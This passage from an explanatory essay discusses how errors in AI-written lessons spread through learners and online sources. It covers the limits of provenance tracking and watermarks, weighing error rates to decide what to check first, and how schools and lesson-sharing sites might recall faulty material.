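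This rule matters for the loop because chatbots cite Wikipedia so often. But it is hard to enforce, and according to the guideline itself, some people write in a style similar to a model's. It also can't stop a learner who picked up a false claim from an AI-written lesson from adding it to an article in their own words. The older requirement to cite a reliable source is a better defence against that. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how an organisation that trains new editors spot-checks their citations to make sure the sources exist. A thorough check would also confirm that each source supports the sentence, since an editor can cite a real book for a claim it doesn't contain.

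### Origin is not accuracy

Even a complete provenance record doesn't show whether a lesson is correct. A lesson correctly labeled as AI-written may contain no errors, and the fox terrier comparison spread under the names of well-qualified human authors.

Knowing the origin could still help a school decide what to check first, but only if AI and human material have different error rates. Suppose a school has 1,000 worksheets, 240 of them AI-written, and time to check 100. If 7% of each kind contain an error, checking 100 AI-written sheets finds 7 faulty ones on average, the same as checking 100 at random. If 14% of the AI-written sheets and 5% of the human-written ones contain an error, checking 100 AI-written sheets finds 14 on average, about twice as many as a random check. The audits of AI material included no human-written material for comparison, so it is unclear which case is more realistic.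 A strong current model might well be more accurate than people.

Provenance tracking also can't follow ideas that learners repeat in their own words. If a Munich student repeats GPT-4's misreading of the regression coefficient on a forum a year later, the post has no watermark, and a detector that classifies it as human-written is correct. An archive records when the post went online and the forum records who wrote it, but nothing connects the misreading to GPT-4.

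Tracking can therefore measure how much AI-written material goes online directly, which is d in the formula for spread, but not how much spreads through learners. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the learners, as in the proposed chain experiment.

### Checking and recalling lessons

Checking content works no matter who wrote it. Substituting x = 0 into x² = 3x shows that x = 3 is not the only solution, whether the incomplete answer came from a chatbot, a textbook or a pupil's blog. The effort required varies greatly by subject, which matters because easy checks are what let people escape Rogers' paradox. Software can test algebra and computer programs in a fraction of a second, while a date needs a reliable source and a historian may have to spend an hour on a disputed cause. Framing is even harder to check, because a text can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate.

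Some school systems and publishers already check content for errors, whether or not AI wrote it. Texas law requires publishers to guarantee that their school materials are free of factual errors, and OpenStax publicly corrects errors in its books. Neither practice covers a quiz that a teacher makes with a chatbot.

When an error gets through, someone has to reach the people who received it. In 2022 the Japanese publisher Tokyo Shoseki reprinted a high-school atlas and replaced pupils' copies after finding that it needed about 1,200 corrections. In a cruder recall, Farnsley Middle School told pupils to tear pages out of their agendas. Both recalls were possible because all the faulty copies were the same and the publisher or school knew who had them.

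AI-written lessons seldom meet either condition. Every pupil may have received a different version, and the teacher may not have kept any of them. A watermark doesn't help much, because Anthropic's and Google's published designs contain no information about the user, the request or the date. A school would need its own log of which model wrote each piece, what the teacher asked for and who received the result. The Munich researchers had such records, so when they discovered that GPT-4 had misread the variable for children, they could find all 30 comments with the mistake. Someone would have to decide how long to keep the log, since it would also show what every pupil had trouble with.

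A recall helps more the sooner it comes. If classes use a worksheet at an even rate over a 40-week school year and a teacher finds an error in week 10, withdrawing the worksheet then spares about three-quarters of the classes. The other quarter need a correction that includes the right explanation.

No school system or publisher seems to have announced a process for recalling AI-written lessons. Lesson-sharing sites may be best placed to start one, since many require an account and so already have records of who downloaded what. If a site learned of an error in a worksheet, whether a model or a person wrote it, the site could withdraw the worksheet and send a corrected version to every teacher who had downloaded the original.
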